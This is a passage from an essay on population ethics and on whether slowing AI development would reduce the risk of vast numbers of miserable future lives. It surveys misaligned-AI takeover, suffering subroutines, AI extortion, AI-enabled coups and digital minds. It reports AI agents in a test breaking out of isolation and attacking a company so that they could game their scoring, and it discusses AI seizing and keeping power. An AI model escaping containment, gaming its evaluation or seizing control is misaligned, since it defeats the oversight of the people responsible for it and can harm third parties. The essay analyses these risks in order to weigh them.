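The first row bears directly on AI. Suppose that a fast path and a slow path would lead to futures with equal amounts of happiness, but the fast one would involve more suffering. The happiness on the fast path may be enough to justify that future over an empty world, but it can't justify choosing it over the slow path, which has just as much happiness. So even someone who thinks happiness can offset a lot of suffering has a reason to slow AI if slowing would reduce misery without reducing happiness.

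The fourth row is the least comfortable. Pummer thinks our intuitions mislead us there because we can't properly imagine a life with no suffering. Amy would have to go 40 years without a moment of frustration or boredom, and be perfectly content with dying at 40. He may be right, though a believer in wide views will say that Bobby's extra 20 years obviously matter. All real lives contain some suffering, so the dispute has limited practical importance.

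The last row requires another principle. Pummer introduces it with a case where creating Amy would also save an existing person, Fred, from breaking his toe. It seems you should press the button. But 6 months of suffering outweighs a broken toe, and a permitting reason doesn't change that, so the theory so far makes pressing the button merely optional. According to the Silencing Principle, if a person's own happiness permits you to create them rather than take some alternative, it also wholly or partly silences the reason their suffering gave you to take that alternative. Once Amy's happiness silences the reason against creating her, the reason to save Fred's toe is enough to require pressing the button. In the last row, Bobby's extra 20 years silence much of the reason against creating him, while the reason against creating Amy keeps its full strength.

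Happiness silences suffering only within the same life. In Miserable Non-Identity II, a red button creates Amy, who has 6 months of suffering and no happiness. A green button creates 100 people with 100 years of happiness each, and Bobby, who has 3 years of suffering and no happiness. Pummer assumes that the 100 happy people make it permissible to press the green button. But their happiness doesn't silence Bobby's suffering, because none of it is his. The requiring reasons still favour the red button on balance, so you may press the green one but you don't have to.

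So it can be permissible to bring about a happy civilisation that includes some miserable people, even though their misery is a serious reason not to. On this theory, the Asymmetry could give a government a good reason to slow AI without making it wrong to carry on. Pummer leaves largely open how to weigh such reasons against the interests of existing people, which is what a government would most need to know.

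### Adding up whole lives

Thomas counts each person's overall welfare instead of counting happiness and suffering separately. Amy's life is good overall, so on his approach there is no reason against creating her. His approach also makes the arithmetic easier, and he gives an exact rule for how good lives can offset bad ones.

Take two options, x and y. Let N be the total welfare of people who exist on both, B the total welfare of contingent people with bad lives, and G the total welfare of contingent people with good lives. In the simplest of his theories, the strength of the reason to choose x over y is

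[N(x) − N(y) + B(x) − B(y)] offset by [G(x) − G(y)].

"Offset by" means that the second bracket can move the first towards zero but never past it. If the two brackets have the same sign, the second has no effect. If the result is zero, either option is permissible.

One choice is between creating nobody and creating Eve, Cain and Abel. Abel's misery gives a reason of strength 1 to create nobody. Eve and Cain have 20 units of welfare between them, which is more than enough to cancel that reason, so you may do either. If Abel's welfare were −30, a reason of strength 10 would remain and creating the group would be wrong. If Abel weren't in the group, the first bracket would be zero, and no amount of happiness could make it a duty to create anyone.

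Because the rule only adds, it permits the thousand lives of torment if there are enough lives barely worth living. Pummer avoids this result only by doing without a formula.

The second bracket of the rule contains the difference in happiness between the two options, and this detail matters a great deal for AI. Suppose you can create either Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, or Abel at 5. The happy lives are equally good in both options, so nothing offsets Cain's misery and you should create Abel. Thomas considers an alternative on which each option's happy lives offset its own miserable ones. Eve's happiness would then offset Cain's misery, and either choice would be fine. He finds this less plausible, and it does seem wrong. If Cain asks why you created him, pointing to Eve is a poor answer, because you could have created someone equally happy without making anyone miserable. But if the alternative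 were right, a fast path's own happiness could offset its misery even when a slower path would have avoided that misery with no less happiness.

### One outcome at a time, or the whole gamble

So far the results of each choice have been certain. In a case Pummer calls Expectably Happy Amy, there is a 99% chance that Amy would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and a 1% chance that she would have 6 months of suffering and no happiness.

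If happiness can offset suffering only within each possible outcome, you shouldn't create her. The bad outcome contains no happiness to offset her suffering, so the 1% risk of it is a reason against creating her. The good outcome gives you no duty to create her, so nothing counters that reason. You would have to refuse even if the risk were one in a billion. If happiness can offset suffering across the whole gamble, her expected 59.4 years of happiness can be weighed against less than two days of expected suffering. Pummer, following Thomas, takes this second approach and thinks you may create her. It's hard to disagree, since nearly all parents take a gamble of this kind.

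Thomas argues that this also commits us to accepting that happiness in one life can offset suffering in another. Suppose you can create Ann, Bea and Cat, and there are three equally likely results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Each row is a gamble for one person, with a two-in-three chance of a good life and a one-in-three chance of a slightly bad one. If you may take that gamble for Ann, presumably you may take it for all three people. Each column contains two people at 10 and one at −1, the same as the group of Eve, Cain and Abel. So if the gamble is acceptable for one person, creating that group is acceptable too.

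Three principles make the argument precise. The first is that two choices are equivalent if every person faces the same chances in both. The second is that they are equivalent if, in every possible state of the world, the same number of people have the same things at stake, no matter who they are. The third is that multiplying everybody by the same number changes nothing. Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts in cases without risk determine its verdicts in cases with risk. To apply his rule to gambles, you use the expected values of N, B and G.

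Suppose Policy 1 will certainly lead to 10¹⁷ lives, 99% of them happy and 1% miserable. Policy 2 has a 99% chance of leading to 10¹⁷ happy lives and a 1% chance of leading to 10¹⁷ miserable ones. Suppose also that the miserable lives are as bad as the happy ones are good. Both policies have 10¹⁵ expected miserable lives and 99 times as many expected happy ones. If happy lives in one possible outcome can offset miserable lives in another, both policies are permissible when the alternative is an empty future. If they can offset only miserable lives in the same outcome, Policy 1 is still permissible, but Policy 2 has 10¹⁵ expected miserable lives with no happy lives to offset them. A small risk of a miserable future is like Policy 2, so how long AI is worth delaying depends heavily on which kind of offsetting we allow.

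Someone who gambles on Amy's behalf might still reject Policy 2. If Amy turns out to be miserable, you can at least tell her that the gamble was a very good bet for her. You can't say this to the people in the miserable version of Policy 2 if the happy version would have contained different people, because none of them ever had a chance of a happy life. Since people who never exist can't complain, it would be strange to justify actual misery by their gratitude.

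This reply conflicts with the second principle, which ignores who is who. Thomas has a defence based on the philosopher Anna Mahtani's work. If we pick out future people by their order of birth, the first child born in 2300 exists in both versions of Policy 2 and has a 99% chance of a happy life, so the policy is a good bet for that child. It isn't a good bet if we pick people out by their genes. Thomas calls this way of redescribing cases "admittedly suspicious", but he thinks it's hard to explain why one description should have special status.

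I think the natural answer for someone who bases ethics on complaints is that only people can have complaints, not places in a queue. But that answer needs a worked-out theory behind it, and Thomas has one while his opponents mostly don't. So the view that a chance of happiness can offset a risk of misery has strong support when the same person might be happy or miserable, and weaker support when a risk of misery for some people comes with a chance of happiness for others.

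### What the theories imply about the long term

Thomas develops four theories of the Asymmetry, two narrow and two wide, with one "hard" and one "soft" theory in each pair. Only the soft theories allow happy new lives to justify any loss to people who exist anyway. On the wide theories, only the surplus of contingent people in the more populous option counts as extra.

He applies all four to a simplified choice about the future. The status quo will probably lead to a great future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives, with small and equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future. The drab future has just as many people, but their lives are barely worth living on average, and some are bad. You can either replace extinction with a great future or replace the drab future with one, and both options would burden present people equally.

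| Theory | Keep the status quo | Remove the extinction risk | Replace the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Narrow, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, hard | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Wide, soft | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

As expected from the Asymmetry, none of the theories requires you to remove the extinction risk. More surprisingly, all four rule out the status quo, because the drab future contains bad lives and replacing it removes them without any loss of happiness. These theories therefore never require slowing AI for the sake of future people if doing so mainly reduces the risk of extinction, but they support it much more strongly if it mainly makes bad futures less likely.

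The result depends on assuming that the expected misery in the drab future exceeds the loss to present people. It also depends on comparing the happiness of the two options. In the narrow, hard theory, if each option's happy lives could make up for its own miserable ones, you would have to keep the status quo. Still, in a 2019 talk about the paper, Thomas concluded that a great many views would support efforts to reduce "the number and severity of bad future lives", even at some sacrifice to the current generation. That seems right as long as the efforts would work.

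Choices among three or more options still raise difficulties. Pairwise reasons can run in a circle, so that you ought to choose y over x, z over y and x over z. Thomas handles this with beatpath, a vote-counting method that in effect breaks a circle at its weakest link. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes a case that remains a problem. You can create Amy at welfare level 1, Bobby at 100, or both at 10. Narrow theories allow you to create Amy alone if you can't create both. If you can create both, the narrow, soft theory implies that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice. Adding the option of creating both therefore makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong.

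Thornley finds this very implausible. It's like a diner switching from apple pie to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Wide theories avoid this case, but he argues that they make right and wrong depend on irrelevant details, such as whether you carry out your choice by pulling one lever or two. Campbell and Kaczmarek, in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, likewise argue that Thomas's theory and three similar ones avoid the problem in the table of Adam and Eve but face others that are "no less severe". These are good reasons to doubt the details of the theories, but they do little to undermine the judgment that we should choose a future with less misery and no less happiness.

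### Is neutrality greedy?

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome objected that neutrality about creating people is "greedy". Adding a happy person can cancel out a real harm, even though we'd expect a neutral addition to leave everything else as it was.

Suppose Adam exists anyway, with a welfare of 10, and that adding Eve at 8 is neutral. Then Adam at 10 with Eve at 8 is no worse than Adam at 10 alone. Having both at 9 gives the same total, shared more equally, so it is at least as good as having Adam at 10 and Eve at 8. It follows that having both at 9 is no worse than having Adam at 10 alone. But Adam has lost a unit of welfare, and anyone who thinks Eve's existence is neutral should say that only his loss matters and that the change is for the worse.

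A reckless AI company might kill millions of existing people and then point to the vast number of happy people its technology will eventually make possible. If the existence of those happy people is neutral but can still offset the harm, we reach the uncomfortable conclusion that we can't say the company made things worse.

On a hard theory, happy new lives never make up for a loss to existing people. Thomas sees two drawbacks. First, it's puzzling that Eve's happiness could justify creating miserable Abel but not a small loss to Adam. Second, a hard theory makes it wrong to continue the human race if doing so leaves the present generation even slightly worse off. A hard theory also has to reject a step in Broome's argument. On this theory, you may add Eve at 8 while Adam stays at 10, and levelling them both to 9 is no worse, but you may not choose that result over Adam alone at 10. These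 verdicts are consistent only because "ought to choose" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, as "worse than" is supposed to.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Thomas presents new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm, though it can never require it. A defender of this soft position can reply that good lives offset only a limited amount of harm. Eve's 9 units can offset a loss to Adam of at most 9 units. The total view would allow the same trade and would often require it. This is a fair answer to a total utilitarian, but it offers existing people little reassurance, since 10¹⁷ happy lives would be enough to offset the deaths of all of them.

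Pummer can resist that conclusion because he doesn't have to add up permitting reasons in this way. He imagines using some resources either to save 100 existing people for certain or to get a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁰ happy people. The expected number of happy people is 100 billion, but he isn't committed to measuring the strength of the permitting reason by that number. His view is also a little greedy, though, because he accepts that letting the 100 die would plausibly be permissible if the 10²⁰ people were very likely to exist as a result.

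His theory nevertheless contains the best reply to Broome. Even when a permitting reason from other people's happiness means that going ahead isn't wrong, Adam's loss or Bobby's misery still counts in full as a reason to do something else. The permission also holds only if the extra happiness can't be had without the harm. If a slower path to AI would lead to an equally happy future, the happiness of the fast future doesn't make it permissible to harm existing people or create miserable new ones.

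## How advanced AI could lead to large numbers of miserable lives

The theories above support slowing AI only if advanced AI might produce large numbers of miserable lives. Misery risk is the probability that the future contains a very large number of such lives. Most researchers on the subject write about "s-risks" (suffering risks). Sotala and Gloor (2017) define these in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

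Bad futures differ in how common misery is. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of people have hellish lives, but the population is so big that this fraction suffers more than everyone in history put together. In a net suffering outcome, miserable people outnumber happy ones at some point. In the worst case, miserable people outnumber happy ones over all the generations that will ever live. Anyone who denies that happy lives can make up for miserable ones has reason to fear all three, though Thomas's additive rule could permit an astronomical suffering outcome in a mostly happy future.

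Even if only a tiny fraction of future minds were miserable, their number could be large. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of those were miserable, there would be ten trillion miserable lives around that star.

### Why misaligned AI is more likely to kill people than to torment them

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. In the standard story, a company builds a misaligned system much more capable than any human, and the system takes control. Humans might try to switch it off, and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. It could solve both problems by killing them or by leaving them alive with no power. Tormenting them would waste resources for almost any goal the system might have.

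In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection applies at least as strongly to predictions of mass misery, which usually include even less detail about how events would unfold.

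Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do harm without aiming to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article in the Czech outlet SMARTmania, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them so that they could game it. The attack was far from a threat to humanity, but it is consistent with the idea that an AI system could hurt people in pursuit of another goal.

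Disempowerment is harder to classify than death, because people who survive under the control of an AI might live comfortably, as many pets do, or in dreadful conditions. Surveys tend to combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so we can't tell from the results which of these the respondents had in mind.

Sentient beings could also exist after human extinction. Wild animals might survive, as might any digital minds that people had already created. An AI that killed everyone might build conscious workers or run conscious simulations, and it could create more minds than humanity ever did. So someone who is neutral about the absence of happy future people can't assume that extinction by AI would end suffering.

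### Misaligned AI that creates suffering minds

Pain teaches animals to avoid injury. Sotala and Gloor worry that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would find a similar use for it. Such a system might need huge numbers of less capable agents to run its mines and factories. If the most efficient way to keep them on task involved something like pain, a system that placed no value on avoiding suffering would have no reason to choose another design. These agents are usually called "suffering subroutines".

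They might also have very little happiness. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy encourages open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers would have plenty of use for fear but little for joy.

An AI might also simulate people to study human psychology, in enough detail that the simulations were conscious, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Or it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals, to work out how often intelligent life arises.

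Nearly all the victims in these cases would be newly created, so presentists and necessitarians would give their misery no weight.

For this to happen, an AI must take control and be indifferent to suffering, both of which people who worry about misaligned AI already fear. But the AI must also have a use for the agents or simulations, they must be conscious, and their lives must be bad on balance. There is little evidence for these further steps. Animal pain shows that pain was useful in evolution, but evolution couldn't edit minds directly, and a superintelligence presumably could. A thermostat corrects errors without suffering, and the philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated entirely by differences between greater and lesser pleasure. Sotala and Gloor themselves say that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering needs something specific, such as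 a particular kind of self-model, though nobody knows whether it does.

An AI could do this without being hostile to humans. If its makers taught it to care only about humans, it could treat the humans it ruled very well and be indifferent to the misery of its workers. Even a utilitarian AI might accept suffering workers if it was in a hurry to settle other planets. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, and an AI that acted on this estimate might not wait for technology that would spare its workers.

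#### Near misses

In a near miss, which Bostrom calls a "flawed realization", the AI's values are close to human ones but wrong in some crucial respect. An AI trying to build a good human future would fill the universe with people, so a mistake about what makes the future good could affect an enormous number of lives. If its goals had nothing to do with people, it would have little reason to create so many.

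An AI that learns its values from human behaviour could treat people's desire to see wrongdoers suffer as a permanent part of what we value, and so keep offenders alive to punish them. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could preserve suffering that most of us would want to prevent.

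A near miss could also come from a technical error. If a system has a full description of human values and is designed to fulfil them as much as possible, a small bug might reverse the sign of its goal, so that it fulfils them as little as possible. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has therefore proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values. Without one, reversing its goal wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death.

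A near miss threatens existing people as well as new ones, because an AI with nearly human values would probably keep existing people alive. But it would make their lives miserable only if alignment succeeded almost completely and the remaining error was one of the worst possible. Most errors would presumably be much milder. An AI that undervalued novelty, for example, might give everyone the same pleasant afternoon forever, which would be a waste but would not make them miserable. There doesn't seem to be any published estimate of what fraction of near misses would produce miserable lives.

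Near misses create a problem for safety research, because improving alignment from hopeless to nearly adequate may turn some futures where everyone would have died into futures where many people suffer. Sotala and Gloor still expect alignment work to reduce s-risks, because almost no one wants these outcomes and a well-aligned AI could help prevent them. That seems right if alignment succeeds, but it is less obviously right if alignment only nearly succeeds.

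### Conflict and threats between AI systems

If several powerful AI systems exist at once, one of them might create suffering on purpose to put pressure on another. Suppose system A aims to prevent suffering and system B aims only to gain resources. B threatens to create a billion minds in agony unless A hands over half its territory. The threat gives B leverage only because A aims to prevent suffering. If A gives in, nobody suffers this time, but A has shown that such threats work. If A refuses, B may carry out the threat, perhaps because it committed to doing so in advance to make the threat credible.

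The victims would usually be minds that B created for the purpose, but B could also take existing people hostage.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls this type of s-risk "agential", meaning that powerful agents cause the harm intentionally. It distinguishes agential s-risks from incidental ones, such as suffering subroutines, and from natural ones, which involve no agent. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the same organisation is about how to stop advanced AI systems from failing to cooperate in this way.

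Such threats would lead to mass misery only if no single power is dominant, at least one power is willing to make them, and bargaining breaks down. Strikes and wars show that human bargaining can break down even when both sides would have preferred a deal. Advanced AI systems might do better, because they might be able to inspect each other's programming and make agreements that neither could break. But being able to make unbreakable commitments would also make their threats more credible, so it's hard to say whether greater intelligence would help.

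Sotala and Gloor consider giving AI systems a simple fallback goal that takes over if their main goals fail. If that goal were to reduce suffering, rival systems would have a reason to create suffering to coerce them, a tactic that would not work against an AI indifferent to suffering.

The evidence for this route is the weakest of the four, consisting mostly of game theory and comparisons with human extortion. No one seems to have published a probability for it. It still deserves some attention because the suffering would be deliberate. An AI making threats would have an incentive to create as much suffering as possible, whereas an AI that created it as a side effect would create only as much as its work required.

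### A dictatorship that never ends

Dictators need soldiers who are willing to shoot and officials who carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what might happen if AI removed this dependence. It considers how a small group, or even one person, might seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson and his coauthors think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson also discusses AI systems with secret loyalties and the rapid automation of armed forces.

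Lock-in would make such a coup much worse than past ones. *What is lock-in?* quotes Finnveden's definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Dictatorships usually end because subjects revolt, foreign enemies win, or the ruler dies and his successors quarrel. AI soldiers and officials wouldn't grow old or lose faith in the cause. The regime could copy its founding values exactly into each new generation of machines, and if it controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explored how advanced AI could produce this kind of stability in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022).

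The first victims would be existing people. After them would come their descendants, who are contingent and could be far more numerous.

But a permanent dictatorship would not necessarily make its subjects miserable, since many people under oppressive governments have lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor mention a study that found people in Calcutta's slums were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect, and took pleasure in their families and their faith. They add that people who are satisfied with their lives can still have bad feelings. A dictator with an AI workforce could keep his subjects comfortable at very little cost, but he would have less reason to, since he would no longer need them to work, fight or pay taxes.

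The misery might be concentrated among prisoners, dissidents and hated minorities. If a regime ruled ten billion people per century for a million years and kept one in a thousand in conditions worse than death, it would produce 100 billion miserable lives, mainly because it lasted so long. New technology could also make each of these lives worse. Sotala and Gloor imagine criminals kept alive indefinitely for punishment, and slaves whose owners can heal any injury and then inflict it again. They point out that the Romans enjoyed watching people forced to fight as gladiators, so we can't assume every future society would find this repellent.

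The evidence for the first part of this route is fairly good. Coups and prison camps have happened many times, and it is well known that rulers depend on their subordinates. The evidence that AI could keep a regime in power for thousands of years is necessarily theoretical, because this has no precedent. There is even less evidence about how many people would be miserable under such a regime.

A human coup might also end with a misaligned AI in power. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use humans to control it, which would make it much easier for the AI to keep the power for itself.

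### Digital minds that people treat badly

The last route could come about through ordinary commerce, without a misaligned superintelligence or a tyrant. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

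The median expert gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The median probability that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimates suggest that digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

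Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. That bias may not affect the estimated timing much, because a separate survey of AI researchers and the American public also found a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience.

The number of miserable lives could grow quickly because software is easy to copy. A digital mind might also run much faster than a brain. *Digital Minds* explains that such a mind could fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours. The article also cites the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, who suggest that digital suffering could quickly swamp other suffering.

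People might treat such minds badly. The median expert expected companies to produce 65% of them and only 37% to be created intentionally, so many owners might not realise that their software could suffer. Experts broadly expected the public to underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. They also mentioned painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection as reasons for pessimism. Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had begun to assess the welfare of its systems.

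Factory farming is the obvious precedent. Humans slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and few of the people who ate them wanted animals to suffer, but they wanted cheap meat. Sotala and Gloor report a reply from Ben West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy", and that the same laziness will reduce suffering if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than meat from farms. For digital minds, then, a lot depends on whether happy workers cost more than miserable ones. Bostrom pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects that emulated human brains would work most of the time and generally be happy. Several of Caviola and Saad's experts also thought that happy digital minds might be more productive, or that developers could design them to enjoy their work, but nobody has been able to test any of these ideas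 yet.

Some people might want digital minds to suffer. Computer game players already kill thousands of simulated opponents, and Sotala and Gloor imagine game worlds in which those opponents are conscious. They also consider a plan to give every living human control of a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sadists would control some of these places, since the plan would include all eight billion people.

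All these victims would be new minds that might never have existed. The Asymmetry seems to apply to them whether or not they are made of silicon. If a digital mind has a life not worth living, it has as good a complaint about its creation as Zeke has about his. But we don't know whether a given system can suffer. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* distinguishes AI "moral patients", whose interests really matter, from digital minds, which are systems with strong enough evidence of moral patienthood to deserve a response. A company could therefore owe its systems some care before anyone knew whether they were conscious.

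Caviola and Saad also asked whether the total welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one is created. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer from 52 experts was 5, or slightly positive. A fifth of the experts expected a negative total, but this does not imply a 20% probability of mass suffering.

A positive total could also include a great deal of misery. If there were a billion digital minds and 99% of them were happy, the total would probably be positive even if the other ten million were miserable. An expert who expected this outcome could still answer "strongly positive".

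This route is possible only if computers can suffer. If they can, it is probably the most likely of the four, because it requires only that people keep treating software as they do now.

### What the probability estimates measure

There seems to be no survey on the probability of mass misery. The closest surveys are by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked large numbers of AI researchers several times since 2016 how likely advanced AI is to be "extremely bad" for humans, with human extinction as the example. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives a 2023 result for this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 results for a separate question about extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September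 2026.

Three other sources use different questions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, from September 2026, reports the views of more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

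| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Advanced AI is "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity | About one in three |
| AI Impacts, 2023, from IFLScience | "Extremely bad" for humans, e.g. extinction | 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance |
| AI Impacts, 2023, 1,321 answers, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
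| AI Impacts, December 2024, 1,489 answers, from SMARTmania | Human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, from NDTV | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

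The last two rows have little to do with the risk of miserable lives, because a single expensive accident could satisfy either of them even if everyone went on to have a happy life.

The AI Impacts figures are more relevant but also more controversial. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion piece in *Scientific American*, criticises how the survey frames its extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted for the 2024 survey responded, and results can depend heavily on who answers. When organisers put an adapted version of the extinction question to the audience at a public Harvard event, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to come to an event on AI risk, and the wording was slightly different.

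Individual guesses vary even more, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which notes that people mean different things by "doom". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These are personal judgments about extinction, and someone who is nearly certain of extinction may think mass misery very unlikely.

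Misery risk could be higher than the figures for "extremely bad" outcomes, as well as lower. The question is about what is bad for humans, so a future in which a trillion miserable digital workers serve a rich and contented humanity could count as excellent. A huge and mostly happy civilisation might also get a good rating, even if ten billion people in it were miserable.

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they don't give a number for either. Their claim is easier to believe for astronomical suffering outcomes than for futures where most people are miserable. In a large enough population, even very rare misery adds up to more suffering than there has been in all of history, and rare misery is hard to prevent. A future where most people are miserable would require a much larger and lasting failure. Someone who rejects offsetting should therefore think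 the risk of an unacceptable future is much higher than someone who accepts it should, even if they agree about what AI is likely to do.

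## Whether slowing AI makes miserable futures less likely

A misery risk, however large, is a reason to slow AI only if slowing would reduce the expected misery. Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to a vast number of miserable lives, and that this chance is the same whether the most advanced systems arrive in 2030 or in 2040. Waiting would then only postpone the misery. If the bad future would otherwise last a million years, starting it ten years late would shorten it by at most 0.001%. But if the chance is only 1% and waiting ten years would halve it, anyone who counts the misery of future people has a strong reason to wait.

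Delay can change the odds only if early decisions have lasting effects. AI Impacts published an argument that they probably do, and that care might therefore be worth more than speed even if AI had no chance of causing extinction. The systems companies build now will shape the next ones, so different starting points may lead to very different futures. A civilisation whose first human-level AIs were copies of human brains would probably develop differently from one that started with chatbots.

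Most work on timing is about extinction. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. By these estimates, delay reduces the total risk as long as other risks add less than one point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add about 0.0001 of a point a year.

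The comparison changes if the concern is misery, because an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible for existing people but wouldn't create any miserable ones. On an asymmetric view, the other extinction risks that build up during a delay therefore count much less against delaying. The state risks that matter most for misery are those such as a stable tyranny that arises without advanced AI. McAleese calls his figures very uncertain, and nobody seems to have estimated, even roughly, how much a year of delay would change misery risk.

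### What people could do with the extra time

The most obvious use of the extra time is alignment research. Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about s-risks, argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) that developers in a race have to build whatever will win. They have little time for precautions that don't help with that, such as making sure an AI won't run conscious simulations or use suffering subroutines. These precautions take time and effort and mainly benefit beings who don't exist yet, so they are easy to drop.

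The timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and finally a long period with little improvement. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This pattern of progress is an assumption, though a plausible one.

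A pause after AGI is built would help with misalignment much more than with the other routes to misery. A few months with a finished system might tell researchers whether it tries to deceive them. But laws about who may command an army of AI soldiers need legislatures and courts, and protections for digital minds need public support, and having a finished system doesn't speed up either process. For these purposes, ten years before AGI might be worth far more than one year after it. Bostrom's recommendation doesn't account for this, because he considers only existing people and sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" considerations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the restriction to existing people, objecting that Bostrom's choice of what to study now and what to leave for later could itself encourage recklessness.

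Extra time could also make the people who control AI wiser or kinder. Tomasik imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have lacked the wisdom gained over the centuries since, and he thinks they would have made worse decisions about AI than we would. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects if they grow slowly.

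Tomasik also gives the case against his view. Conditions are fairly good now and could get worse, for instance in another cold war. Carl Shulman pointed out to him that rising incomes are correlated with stable democracy, peace and more liberal values, so a richer world might be more careful. Tomasik replies that we should ask how much wiser the world gets for each step in technology, and whether slower growth would increase that amount. This is a good question, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure the answer.

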